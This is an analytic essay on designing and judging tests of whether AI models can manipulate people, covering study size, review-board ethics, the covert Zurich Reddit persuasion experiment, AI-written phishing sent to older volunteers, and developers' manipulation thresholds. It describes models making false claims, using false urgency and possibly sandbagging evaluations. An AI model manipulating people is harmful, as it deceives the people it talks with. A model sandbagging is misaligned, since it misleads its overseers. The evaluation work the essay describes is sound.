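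Excluding results can more than double the cost of a study. In the MindGames role-play experiment, Moore and colleagues kept 184 of 413 games, or 45%. At that rate, an evaluator who wants 392 usable results per group has to collect 880, and the cost of three groups rises from $9,408 to $21,120. Moore and colleagues had planned 200 games per condition, but so many participants dropped out that the full sample would have cost too much, so they halved the target before looking at the data. The 43 and 44 games left in the hidden condition were enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 29 points or more between o3 and people, so it is unsurprising that the 17-point gap they found was not significant.

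The participants also played 2.7 games each on average, and several games with the same person provide less information than the same number with different people. If *m* is the number of games per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results, the required number of games is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1.34, or about a third more games.

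Exclusions can also bias the result when the persuader influences who is excluded. This was not a risk for most of the games Moore and colleagues excluded, because they removed those games for a choice the target made before receiving any messages. People who leave during a conversation are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 people talk with a manipulative model, 40 switch plans, and 15 of the others leave in annoyance. If the evaluator drops those 15, the switching rate rises from 40% to 47%, and the model looks more effective because it drove people away. The main analysis should include everyone assigned to a group and count those who left as not switching.

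### Testing in stages

Few developers can afford a full study of every new version of a model, but testing in stages helps them decide when they need one. They can start with automated screening, which uses questions about tactics and conversations with simulated targets. Screening can overstate or understate the risk. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used manipulative cues more often in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with people, while in MindGames, testing o3 only on the rational bot would have made it look harmless. Developers should therefore not stop testing a model because of a low screening score if it is much more capable than any version already tested on people.

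The next stage is a small pilot, for example with 50 people in each of three groups, which would cost $1,200 at $8 per person. A pilot can show whether participants understand the task and believe that their money is at stake, how many drop out, how widely their answers vary and whether anyone becomes upset. It can't measure the model's effect precisely. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 10 points either way, so an observed difference of 5 points would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from −5 to 15 points.

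Almost no pilot will rule out a worrying effect, so the decision to run a full study has to depend on other evidence. A full study makes sense if the model's screening scores are clearly higher than those of the last model tested on people, or if the result would determine whether the developer adds safeguards. If the developer has already decided to add them, there is less reason to expose thousands of people to manipulation.

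The evaluator can also analyze the full study halfway through and stop early if the effect is clear. Testing twice at the 5% significance level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 8%, but using a level of about 2.9% each time keeps it at 5%. If the study stops early, half of the planned participants are never exposed to the manipulative model.

### What a review board would ask

A review board decides whether research on people may go ahead. Google DeepMind's own board, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, reviewed Akbulut and colleagues' study. Its chairs are independent academics, which is a useful safeguard when a company tests its own product, though a board outside the company would be more independent.

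The board would first ask what participants agree to. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that research participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them about the risks, even low ones. But full disclosure can change what a test measures. Participants in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* had to study nine signs of phishing (fake messages that trick people into revealing information or clicking harmful links) before they sorted any emails. Because they had just been trained and knew to look for phishing, their answers don't show how often people fall for it in everyday life.

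Researchers can give participants a true but general description of the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes an article by psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who give the example of telling people that a study is about news consumption when it is about fake news. They also say that people should know from the start that they are taking part in research and agree to the use of their data, and that researchers should take steps to prevent harm. For a manipulation test, the consent form could add that some information in the study may be misleading and that the researchers will explain it at the end.

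Akbulut and colleagues deceived participants as well as withholding information from them. They told participants in the finance and health studies that they were testing new AI platforms, and led those in the policy studies to believe that local civic groups were partners in the research. A board should ask whether each of these deceptions is necessary. Inventing the civic groups let the researchers measure donations without sending money to a real campaign. However, the researchers also barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the groups and find that they didn't exist, which took away an ordinary defence against manipulation.

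The board would then look at what participants could lose. In the finance study, they could stake a $1 bonus on a supposed replay of past market data, which might double it, leave it unchanged or halve it. No replay took place. Small sums limit the harm, but $3 can matter to someone who does online tasks for a living, so the evaluator should pay everyone the full bonus at the end. The evaluator could also use a real charity. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Participants who donate give up money, but it helps someone, and the researchers don't have to invent an organisation.

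Some people need more protection than a small stake provides. Someone with a gambling problem could be harmed by a model that praises a risky fund, even if the fund is fictional. The evaluator can ask about such problems before the study and give anyone who reports one a different task with the same pay. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of personalised exploitation of vulnerable people to future research.

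Participants must also be free to stop. Akbulut and colleagues asked for at least five exchanges with the model. Under a minimum like that, a participant who expects to lose the payment by leaving early may stay in a conversation that has become unpleasant. The evaluator should pay people for the time they have spent, whenever they leave. The button for leaving should be outside the chat, because a model that is good at manipulation might talk people out of stopping if they had to ask it.

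In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz after the session. A quiz can show that people understood the explanation, but not that their opinions returned to where they would have been without the session. This matters because part of the effect can last for a month, as it did in the British political experiments, and Vanguard reports that a third of the effect lasted that long in the United States. A debriefing should therefore correct the specific false claims that the participant heard and present the missing side of the case. The evaluator can check whether it worked by asking for the participant's opinion again after the debriefing and once more a few weeks later.

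Finally, the board would ask what happens to the data. People tell chatbots about their debts and illnesses, and even their choice of topic can be private. In the health studies, for example, each participant discussed whichever of sleep, digestion or inflammation concerned them most. Participants should be able to have their data deleted after the debriefing, because they don't know what they took part in until then. The evaluator should also remove identifying details and get separate permission before publishing any transcripts.

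### Does the test commit the wrong it measures?

A study that meets all these conditions can still be criticized for harming its participants. Akbulut and colleagues count even a failed attempt at manipulation as a harm, yet about a third of their participants, some 3,400 people, talked with a model instructed to manipulate them. A larger sample improves the measurement but exposes more people to that harm.

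Akbulut and colleagues' participants agreed to take part, but they thought they were testing a financial or health service. Their consent therefore doesn't excuse the deception in the same way as a friend's consent to be deceived by a magician. Participants who consent in general terms to receiving misleading information are closer to the friend's position, although they still can't know which tactic the model will use or how it will feel.

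Another reply is that the harm may be justified. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as harmful "pro tanto", meaning that the harm counts against an action but other reasons can outweigh it. A few minutes of false urgency about a fictional plan do little harm, while releasing a highly manipulative model could harm many people. But the participants bear the harm and others get most of the benefit, so a large enough benefit could seem to excuse almost anything. This justification also works only if the study can answer its question. A test with 86 people per group cannot reliably show whether false urgency beats honest persuasion, so it would expose people to manipulation for little benefit.

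Evaluators can also reduce the number of people they manipulate. They can use simulated targets, although these can't establish how people react, or they can make the groups unequal. Instead of two groups of 392, an evaluator can put 294 people in the manipulative group and 588 in the control group and get the same precision. This exposes a quarter fewer people to manipulation but requires 98 more participants overall, which costs an extra $784.

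None of these replies fully answers the objection. Together they support a small, well-designed test, with consent and a thorough debriefing, when the result will affect a decision, but not routine testing on people just to add a number to a report.

### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025, a covert persuasion experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView showed what can happen when researchers rely on a study's benefits to justify it and don't get consent. The forum's 3.8 million members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. According to Horizons, the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments. The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", which members award to comments that change their view.

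Researchers posted AI-generated comments on Reddit, sometimes posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to a draft of their paper quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they used another model to infer members' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The members had not agreed to any of this, and the forum's rules prohibited bots and undisclosed AI comments.

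The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their statement, in which they argued that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. Their best argument was that members of this forum ask others to change their minds, but those members invited arguments from people, not AI-generated false stories about being raped. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

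Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that a University of Zurich ethics committee reviewed the Reddit study in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding, and the researchers didn't follow it. It is unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo, the university says the lead researcher left in September and started the study only afterwards. But the forum's moderators say the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning.

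At first, a university ethics commission declined to block publication, calling the insights important and the risks minimal. The researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit removed the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the commission said it would review studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The experiment upset many people, and its results could not have been very reliable even if published, because a delta only records what someone was willing to award in public and doesn't show what they believed a month later.

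There were probably other ways to study the question. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking members whether they would accept this type of deception in general, without revealing when it would happen. The commenter suspected they would refuse, which would be a reason not to run the study. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias also conclude that the experiment was unethical.

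In the voter studies that Vanguard describes, researchers recruited thousands of consenting participants on online work platforms and warned them in advance that they would be talking with AI, yet still measured clear changes in opinion.

### Consented tests closer to real fraud

A conversation about a fictional subscription plan is still quite different from fraud, which usually arrives without warning. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a closer test with 108 older volunteers, recruited through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in northern California. They agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails, then received one to three phishing emails written by AI models. Anyone who clicked a link immediately reached a page that explained the study and asked follow-up questions. Some volunteers later gave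 interviews about why they had clicked.

The emails led some of the volunteers to click, but with 108 people, the rate is uncertain. If 10% had clicked, for example, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5% to 17%. The study also measured only the first step of a fraud. Some people who click on a link become suspicious when the next page asks for a password or a payment, so a click doesn't always lead to a loss.

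Other evaluators could copy parts of its design. The volunteers knew they were in a study but not when the messages would arrive, so they had less reason to be on guard than someone sorting emails in a single session. The explanation appeared as soon as someone clicked, when it was most useful. But people who never clicked would not see it, so such a study needs another way to debrief them.

Larger studies of phishing indicate how much the message matters. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. On average, 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. An evaluator who tested a model with only one email could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its ability.

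The same review describes a study in which Williams, Hinds and Joinson analysed nine simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public organisation. Appeals to urgency increased clicks, and appeals to authority increased them more. The researchers used records of past simulations, so they didn't have to deceive anyone again. If an employer already runs such exercises, an evaluator could ask to replace some of the usual emails with ones written by a model and compare the click rates. Employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, so a review board should insist that managers never learn who clicked.

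### What nobody can ethically test

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so an evaluator can't test, for example, whether a model can take someone's savings. The evaluator can still put small amounts of money at stake and vary them. If false urgency raises the share of people who switch to a worse plan by 12 percentage points when that plan costs 10 cents more, by 8 points at $1 and by 3 points at $5, the effect shrinks as the price rises. That makes a large effect on someone's savings less likely in a single conversation, but a fraudster who spends months gaining their trust might still achieve it.

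Long-term emotional dependence is just as difficult to study. Kalla's experiment shows that a study can last eight weeks, but making someone depend on a chatbot to exploit them would itself be a serious harm. Researchers can survey people who already use companion chatbots, but a survey can't show whether the chatbot made them dependent or whether lonely people were more likely to use it.

People in crisis may be unable to consent freely, and a mistake could harm them irreversibly. To test whether a model can manipulate them, evaluators have to rely on simulated targets and on checking the model's replies for manipulative cues.

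Ethical studies may also overstate or understate the risk. People who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than usual, or they may trust the model because they assume researchers wouldn't let it hurt them. Someone may give up $1 without much thought but would check carefully before sending $5,000. But a model can't frighten people much over the loss of a dollar, so a tactic that depends on fear may look weaker than it is. Online workers who do many studies are unlikely to react like an isolated older person who has never used a chatbot.

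Payment may cause the largest overestimate, because it keeps people in conversations they would otherwise leave. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through open persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point. If only one person in ten chose to have the open conversation, and those people reacted like everyone else, the average effect would fall from 21 points to about 2. This argument applies less well to fraud, because a fraudster can contact a million people and needs only a few of them to reply.

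An evaluator can measure some of these biases by varying the conditions at random. Half of the participants could read a consent form that mentions persuasion, while the other half read one that says only that some information may be misleading. Some people could receive their full payment whether or not they continue the chat, to show how many stay by choice. If people who read about persuasion switch plans much less often, the test has probably underestimated the model's effect on people who aren't warned. The warning would also be a cheap safeguard for the developer to try in the released product.

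## Deciding what a result shows about danger

A full study might show that a model using false urgency gets 8 percentage points more people to switch plans than an honest persuader does. To decide whether the model is safe to release, the evaluator still has to compare it with skilled people, since a good salesperson might have managed 15 points. The evaluator also has to estimate how much of the effect would remain outside the study, where people might delete the model's message because nobody is paying them to read it, or switch back within a week. Finally, the evaluator has to check the result against a threshold set in advance, but the developer may never have decided how large an effect would be too large.

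### How models compare with skilled persuaders

The most thorough comparison with people so far is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the study that included donations to Save the Children. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or one of six AI models, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

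The researchers tried hard to give people a chance of winning. They ran a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which proposals to use and were paid for about eight hours of research. Both groups earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to AI, and the four best persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. A British fundraising firm supplied 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

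| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The changes in opinion are relative to the control group. AI moved opinions by about 13 points overall. The comparison with the coached debaters comes from the second experiment, where AI's effect was slightly larger.

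No individual matched the AI average either. The highest estimate for any one person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, was 4 points lower. These estimates pull unusual results towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional individual, but the researchers found no sign of one when they removed that adjustment.

In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more checkable claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that was not statistically significant.

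Before the researchers limited it, the AI wrote replies that averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7 points), and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12.

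Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These figures don't prove that making more claims persuades people, because the slower AI also wrote less and kept people waiting. If it does, each claim may add a little, or more claims may raise the chance that a person hears the argument that suits them. A long list may also just make a case look strong.

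Since the AI's advantage seems to come from supplying information, the study is better evidence about persuasion than about manipulation. But some of that information was false, and participants mostly didn't notice. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to question them. Persuading people by making claims faster than they can check them would be closer to manipulation, especially if many of the claims were false. An evaluator could test this by giving half of the participants a search engine and plenty of time between messages. If the effect shrank sharply for that half, the model had probably benefited from people being unable to check its claims.

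In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more.

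Hackenburg and colleagues called this nearly three times the canvassers' result in the first version of the paper and more than three times in the latest. They don't explain the change, but 21.3 divided by 6.6 is about 3.2. The ratio is quite uncertain. The control group had only 341 people, so the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be about 11 at the bottom of that range and 2.3 at the top. The lead is much more certain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so it is the better figure to quote.

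Comparing a model with people is most useful when the people are doing what the evaluator fears the model will do, under conditions that don't favour either side. None of these experts was told to deceive anybody. They also had to type everything live, without pasting in prepared text, which probably handicapped canvassers who are used to talking. To judge false urgency in the subscription test, the evaluator could hire experienced salespeople, give them the same instructions as the model, and let them prepare messages in advance.

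A model that did worse than the salespeople could still be dangerous, because a fraudster who can't easily hire thousands of good liars can run thousands of copies of the model. But some kinds of influence remain expensive even when conversation is cheap. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is fairly modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

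### Whether the effect survives outside the study

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

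About 14% of the AI's effect therefore remained, compared with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month in the 2025 experiments. The models and topics differed, so the two results can't be combined to show how quickly the effect fades, but they suggest that little of the effect of one conversation usually remains after several months.

How long a manipulative effect must last to be dangerous depends on the harm. Someone who sends their savings to a fraudster has lost the money even if they see through the story the next morning. A campaign that starts six months before an election needs either a lasting effect or repeated conversations. Evaluators should therefore measure the effect at the point when a person would make the harmful decision.

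Even a lasting effect might not appear outside a study. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI beat the experts but calls the experiments contrived and doubts that donations of less than a pound reveal much about real giving. Linch's best guess is that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and influencing whole populations. Linch thinks this mainly because AI persuasion seems to have had much less impact in the world than professional-level skill would suggest. Simon is also sceptical, arguing that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

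The argument that attention limits influence is strong for public opinion. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 2% of them talk with its model for 14 minutes. If each conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points, the average across the million rises by 0.26 points. If only 1.9 of those 12.9 points remain months later, the average is up by 0.04. The same 20,000 conversations could be very profitable for a fraudster. If one in 200 ends with a payment of £500, the fraudster collects £50,000 from 100 victims. Attention is also less of an obstacle when people open a chatbot themselves. But Kalla's covert chatbot had its users' attention for eight weeks and barely moved their opinions, so attention is not the only thing that limits influence.

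A lack of trust may also limit how well AI persuades people. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the participants, and the researchers point out that a friend or a doctor might do better than any AI. People might also discount a message once they know that AI wrote it, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. Trust could also make a model more persuasive, because someone who has relied on the same assistant for a year may question its advice less than a stranger's. A 14-minute experiment can't measure this effect.

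Participants in these experiments also heard only one side. In an election, they would hear from rival campaigns, newspapers and relatives, and if both campaigns used equally persuasive models, the effects might partly cancel out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* disputes this, arguing that AI could also influence a person's allies and social media, until little of what the person saw was independent of the AI. That argument concerns systems with far more control over information than any model in these tests had. But fraudsters can cut a victim off from independent advice on a small scale by telling them not to speak to their bank or family. An evaluator can measure how much of an effect survives opposing arguments by having half of the participants talk next with a second model that argues the other side.

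A persuasive model also needs access to the right people. Hackenburg and colleagues expect logins and identity checks to limit whom AI can reach, and to become stricter as models improve. A model that could talk a bank's payments officer into a large transfer can't do so if its messages never reach the officer. However, the analysts in Anthropic's experiment had chosen to work with the agent that went on to steer most of their decisions. For each harm, evaluators should ask whether the model would have to get past security or the target would already be using it.

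These obstacles don't show that AI persuasion is harmless, and Linch's impression that it has had little effect is only weak evidence of that. Successful influence can go unnoticed, as it did in the Zurich experiment on Reddit until the researchers disclosed it. A lack of visible effects may also mean that few people have tried to use models this way, or that the newest models haven't been available for long.

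Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the lack of visible effects should count. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that models persuade at a professional level outside the laboratory, which is odds of 1.5. If they do, there is a 50% chance that people would have noticed by now. If they don't, there is still a 10% chance of a false alarm. Seeing no effects then gives

1.5 × (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.83, or a 45% chance

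If people would have noticed 90% of the time, the odds would be 1.5 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.17, or a 14% chance. The argument is therefore much stronger in areas where someone records the outcomes. Companies record their sales, so a model that sold as much as a top salesperson should show up in their accounts. But victims of fraud may be too ashamed to report it, and people whose political views a chatbot has shifted may never realize it.

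Linch also argues that experiments may underestimate what models can do. In OpenAI's test with arguments like those on Reddit's ChangeMyView, contractors ranked GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the Zurich experiment on the forum itself, GPT-4o's accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users. The gap doesn't cleanly measure how much ability OpenAI's test missed, because the contractors rated arguments while the forum's members awarded deltas to comments that changed their views, and because the Zurich accounts invented personal histories. Linch considers these lies a reason to take the result more seriously, since people who use AI to do serious harm will lie too.

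An experimental effect is best read as evidence of what a model can do when it has someone's attention and nobody is arguing against it. Before using the effect to predict harm, the evaluator should separately estimate how often those conditions would occur outside the experiment.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional expected harm at a severe scale. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the category much more broadly, as covering models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs, which existing chatbots could already do.

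A model doesn't meet this definition if it changes opinions but not behaviour, or if it succeeds only in a few lucky conversations or only when little is at stake. Google counts harm as additional if it would not have happened in a world without generative AI. The company therefore can't argue that a model falls below the level because competitors' models are just as manipulative. But it can consider those models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

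None of these conditions includes a number, so "substantially" could mean 5 percentage points to one reader and 30 to another. Google could reasonably say that no single number would suit fraud, elections and health. The company expects to revise the level as research progresses.

An alert threshold should give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response, usually adding safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response can include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too cautious. But if Google publishes neither the old figure nor the new one, outsiders can't tell whether the change was justified or just convenient.

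The doubts about real-world effects also influence how strictly Google would guard a model that can manipulate people. Its framework recommends a lower security level for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. An evaluator who expects manipulation to go unnoticed for months would be less confident that society could defend itself.

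### Checking the Gemini 3 Pro verdict

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied its threshold to a new model. Its study of 610 British participants resembled Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies. The control group received flashcards, and participants could sign a petition and make a donation. The model was instructed to persuade people and could choose whether to use manipulative tactics.

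Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, with or without instructions to manipulate. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not close to the alert threshold and that the model had not reached the critical level.

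A reader can check some of this in the report, which describes the control condition and the outcomes, and counts 421 people who talked with a model and 189 controls. It doesn't make clear whether the 421 were split between the two models. If they were, and about 40% of people changed their minds or acted, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more between the models. If 421 people talked with each model, it could detect gaps of about 9 points or more.

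A model can therefore be several points more effective than another even when a test finds "no significant difference" between them. This becomes a bigger problem if a developer compares each model only with the one before it. Four generations could each add 5 points without any single increase being significant, and the last would be 20 points more effective than the original model. To detect this, an evaluator should keep one old model as a fixed reference and test every new model against it.

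Readers can't check whether the results were far below the alert threshold, because the report gives no figure for that threshold. The report's cybersecurity section gives enough detail for readers to follow its reasoning, even if they disagree with it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the cybersecurity alert threshold. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges, which Google DeepMind cites as evidence that the model had not reached the critical level.

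The manipulation study also used lower stakes than the definition describes. The report says that internal experts chose high-risk areas to focus on, but it doesn't name them, and a petition or a small donation is far less serious than severe harm. Its section on manipulation doesn't mention a helpful-only model or training to bring out the model's full ability, and it doesn't discuss sandbagging. Elsewhere, the report says that Gemini 3 Pro solved only 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of its own circumstances. That result makes sophisticated sandbagging less likely, but it doesn't show whether the model sandbagged in the manipulation study.

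Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and the overall rate of overtly harmful responses was low. This is evidence about the model's willingness to produce harmful responses, not about how effectively it can manipulate people. Other tests of willingness can be less reassuring. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT and Claude models had improved since an earlier round of testing, while Gemini had got worse.

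In March 2026, four months after this verdict, Akbulut and colleagues published their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with more than 16 times as many participants. The model succeeded in getting people to stake money, but that doesn't prove the verdict wrong, because the sums were small and Google's definition requires severe harm.

The verdict is also compatible with the results of the contest against human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the six models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which as a group beat champion debaters. A model can persuade people very well on policy questions, with effects that mostly fade within months, and still be unable to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's conclusion is therefore plausible, but readers can't check its most important step.

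If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, its policy is to treat the model with corresponding caution. An evaluator can report such results more strictly by applying the same principle to an alert threshold and comparing it with the top of the plausible range instead of the average. Suppose the threshold is 15 percentage points above the cards and the model scores 8 points above them. The table shows the plausible range for two study sizes, assuming shares near 40%.

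| People per group | Measured effect (points) | Plausible range (points) | Can the evaluator rule out 15 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | −2 to 18 | No |
| 800 | 8 | 3 to 13 | Yes |

Without this rule, a developer would have a reason to run small studies, because they seldom find significant differences.

Less detail is available about later Gemini models. Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complains that the card offers only a quick summary of the tests under the safety framework. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro.

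### Other developers and the European code

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. That version has no threshold for persuasion, so even a model more persuasive than any human canvasser would not trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI's rules against misuse would still apply, but misuse investigations usually start after someone has tried to cause harm, whereas a threshold can delay a release before anyone tries. OpenAI's approach does avoid having to set a persuasion threshold, which nobody yet knows how to do.

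Anthropic does not appear to have published a threshold for manipulation, although it studies influence. Linch mentions a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3 was about as persuasive as people. The more recent experiment with analysts is closer to how customers use Anthropic's products, but it had no stated level at which the agent's influence would be too great.

The European Union's code of practice covers harmful manipulation even when a company's own framework doesn't. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, hosts the text of a safety framework that refers to the code and shows what following it might involve, with sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, independent outside assessors and a report for each model. The November 2025 revision lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risk categories, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical,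 biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a developer that adopted it could not drop manipulation from its assessments. Together with the code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation, this should make it harder to rely on a low score from a single cautious prompt. But a list of risks doesn't define how much manipulation is too much, so readers still need to know what threshold each developer chose and why.

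### What a credible report should disclose

Developers can let others check a verdict without helping manipulators. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code but withheld all except 24 example transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts with recorded outcomes to train a more persuasive model. A credible report should include:

- the harm in question, the people the model would try to influence, and how it would reach them
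- the threshold, the date when the developer set it, and any later changes
- the model version, its safeguards during the test, and the prompts, tools and training that the evaluator used to bring out its ability
- the number of people in each group and for each model, including those who left or whose results the evaluator excluded
- the raw percentages for every outcome, with their margins of error and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect
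- the results for a neutral conversation, an honest persuader and, where possible, skilled people with the same instructions
- evidence that simulated targets react as people do, if the verdict depends on them
- how long the effect lasted and how much the participants stood to lose
- the checks for refusals and sandbagging, including any that gave an unclear answer
- who ran and paid for the test, and what independent reviewers were able to see
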